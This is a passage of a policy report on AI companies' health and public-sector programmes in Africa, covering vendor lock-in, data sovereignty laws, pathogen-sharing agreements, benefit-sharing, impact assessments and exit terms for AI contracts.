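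AI companies have begun to offer African governments help of their own. George describes three programmes, all announced in 2026:

- Horizon1000, announced in January by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, is worth $50 million in money, technology and technical support. It aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda.
- In February the AI company Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum with Rwanda on health, education and the public sector. Government software teams get Anthropic's Claude models, training and credits to pay for use.
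- In May, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation pledged $200 million over four years for health, education and other fields. Anthropic's half consists of credits for Claude and technical support, and the foundation provides grants and expertise.

These figures are promises from programmes less than a year old, and Horizon1000 has until 2028 to reach its 1,000 clinics, so the announcements cannot show whether patients have benefited. The number of clinics with a working tool would be a weak first measure of progress. At Penda Health in Nairobi, for example, the assistant worked in every clinic that used it and improved clinicians' decisions, but had no clear effect on the number of patients whose treatment failed.

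George compares such programmes to *tied aid*, which recipients must spend on goods and services from the donor country. Rich countries commonly gave aid this way after the Second World War. It reduced competition, and the OECD estimates that it can add 15% to 30% to a project's cost. The OECD's aid committee spent decades urging its members to stop.

The comparison is imperfect, as George recognises. A ministry that accepts free credits has no duty to buy anything and can switch to another company's model at any time. But the credits work with only one supplier. If staff are trained on that supplier's tools, and engineers build the record system around them, leaving becomes more expensive each year. The announcement of the Rwandan memorandum does not specify how Anthropic will handle data, what it will charge after the credits run out, or how Rwanda can leave.

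Most of the cost of leaving would probably come from electronic records, technical staff and retraining clinicians rather than from the language model. If Horizon1000 reaches all 1,000 clinics, and each sees 50 patients a day for 300 days a year, a rough calculation puts the model's cost at $600,000 a year, based on the 4 cents per patient it cost in Nairobi. Even at ten times that price, the total would be $6 million, which would be a noticeable expense for a health ministry but probably less than the other costs. A contract that fixed only the model's price would therefore leave much of the cost of leaving unaddressed.

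There is also a good case for the programmes. Sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly six million health workers. Rwanda has about one for every 1,000 patients, less than a quarter of the World Health Organization's threshold for a shortage. A government in that position could sensibly choose an imperfect tool now over an independent one in ten years. Training for government programmers may also remain useful after the contract ends, since someone who has connected one model to a clinic's records can usually connect another.

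The pledge by Anthropic and the Gates Foundation also includes work to improve AI in African languages, and the datasets are to be public. A foundation director told Reuters that governments' fear of depending on one company had influenced this choice. Most of the models tested in Rwanda did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English, a weakness that open datasets would address. A Kenyan start-up could use the datasets to compete with Anthropic, but OpenAI or Google could use them too, and the people whose speech is in the datasets would have no way to stop them. Māori speakers kept their recordings to themselves for this reason.

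### Data sovereignty rules

*Ghanaian MPs propose bill to restrict medical data transfers* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, describes a data sovereignty bill that six members of Parliament proposed in late November 2026. The bill would change Ghana's data protection and public health acts to restrict transfers of identifiable or sensitive medical data abroad made without "prior parliamentary approval or stringent local safeguards". It would also limit a government's ability to outsource national health databases or pathogen profiles to a foreign state.

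The word "or" might let a minister who claimed to have strong safeguards avoid a vote in Parliament. A ban on transfers might also not cover an arrangement like Uganda's, where the data can stay in the country while a foreign official reads them on a screen. A law that covered "access" as well as "transfer" would apply to such arrangements.

Kenya's government signed its agreement even though the country had data protection laws and a data commissioner. This suggests that a policy in favour of data sovereignty does little unless someone outside the executive can enforce it. Ghana's bill would give Parliament a role before an agreement takes effect, which would cost less than a year in court, but patients would still have no direct say.

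Critics of such laws can argue that they could delay sharing during outbreaks. Some of the American pathogen agreements require countries to begin sharing specimens and related data within five days of a request, and few parliaments could hold a proper debate in that time. Psaki argued that refusals harm everyone, noting that five of the Democratic Republic of Congo's nine neighbours had no agreement with the United States during the country's 2026 Ebola outbreak. A law could include a narrow exception for emergencies, with a vote afterwards.

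As a compromise, the senators suggested that a country's own system could automatically calculate totals and export them, so the United States would get its figures without a login. This would make fraud harder to detect, and fraud is a real concern. In 2025, the United States announced that it would withdraw $50 million a year from Zambia over the theft of donated medicines. Auditors could still visit a random sample of clinics and check the totals against the records there.

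In February 2026 Reuters reported that the US State Department had ordered its diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives abroad. Senators contrasted the department's demands for African data with the administration's support for the privacy of Americans' data, and asked whether the administration would object if China made similar demands in return for aid.

### Benefit-sharing

Benefit-sharing means that the people or country that supplied data or samples receive part of what others make from them. A workable clause must specify what triggers a payment, how large it is and who receives it. The idea has a basis in international law. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010, an addition to the Convention on Biological Diversity, calls for fair sharing of the benefits from genetic resources. The pandemic agreement that World Health Organization member states adopted in May 2025 is supposed to include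 a system that trades access to pathogens for vaccines and treatments. The details of that system were still being negotiated when Human Rights Watch published its assessment in June 2026.

The State Department says that each American specimen agreement contains benefit-sharing provisions, but the terms are weak. In five of the six agreements that ProPublica reviewed, the United States promises to prioritise a country's request for a medical product, after meeting its own needs, if developers made the product "primarily" from that country's specimen. If a company developed a vaccine from samples supplied equally by Uganda, Rwanda, Ethiopia and Mozambique, none of the four would have a claim, even if each country's samples were necessary. Nigeria negotiated better terms, under which the United States committed to help it get priority access to products developed with Nigerian specimens, and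 to donations.

Contributions to an AI model are even harder to trace, because a model may learn from millions of records from many countries. Kakraba and colleagues want a health system's share to match the improvement its data produce. To measure that improvement, the company would have to retrain the model without those data, compare the two versions and let someone check the result. A fixed annual fee for access, or free use of the finished model in the country's public clinics, would be less exact but much easier to enforce. For patients to benefit, the contract would in both cases have to send some of the money or services to clinics, since the payment would otherwise go to the treasury.

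### Decoloniality impact assessment

An impact assessment requires an organisation to answer a set of questions about a project's likely effects before starting it. Companies already use these assessments for privacy, and governments use them for the environment. Eke and colleagues propose a *decoloniality impact assessment* for AI, after finding that existing guidance seldom deals with who defined the problem. For a health-data agreement, the questions might include who proposed the project, which other uses of the money the ministry considered, whose medical knowledge the software reflects, and who could end the project.

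The value of an impact assessment would depend on when it was done and whether anyone had to act on it. Human Rights Watch's comparison of seven agreements is a kind of impact assessment, and it found defects, but it came months after the governments had signed and no one had to act on it. An assessor paid by the donor might also find few problems. If a ministry had to publish the assessment before signing, journalists and patients' groups could use it while there was still time to object. Kenya's ruling gives its government a reason to adopt a similar requirement, because a published assessment with a period for comment would be evidence of public participation.

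The decoloniality assessment is mostly untested. Neither ProPublica nor Human Rights Watch mentions one in connection with the American agreements. A ministry could test it fairly simply by using it on some proposed projects and an ordinary privacy assessment on others, then counting how many proposals in each group changed or stopped. If the decoloniality assessment didn't change or stop any, it would only add paperwork.

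### Exit and portability terms

Exit terms govern what happens when one side wants to leave, and portability terms let the user take data and software to another supplier. George argues that AI partnerships should be judged partly by whether datasets and working methods remain useful after a ministry changes provider. For a clinic assistant, a contract could include these terms:

- The ministry can export all records at any time, in a format that other software can read.
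- The software connects to the model in a way that lets engineers substitute another company's model.
- The supplier states its prices for the years after the free credits end.
- Either side must give enough notice for clinics to switch without interrupting care.

Penda Health built its assistant so that the company could switch from OpenAI's model to another. Penda's own engineers wrote the software, but a rural health district usually could not write its own. The district's contract would have to require that the model be replaceable, and someone would have to test whether it was. A ministry could do this by running a few clinics on a rival model for a month each year.

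The United States has most of the power in its aid agreements, so recipient countries get weak promises of notice before funding falls. Ethiopia, Rwanda and Mozambique have only a promise of "best efforts" to give 180 days' warning, and Nigeria has a similar promise of a year's warning. In Uganda, the United States could stop paying in year five and keep its login access to the data for two more years. It would be fairer for funding and access to end on the same day.

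The senators also asked whether the United States would delete the data if an agreement ended, and whether a country would lose aid if it suspended transfers that broke its own laws. A supplier that had trained an AI model on a country's records could delete the records and keep selling the model, so the contract should state before training begins whether this is allowed.
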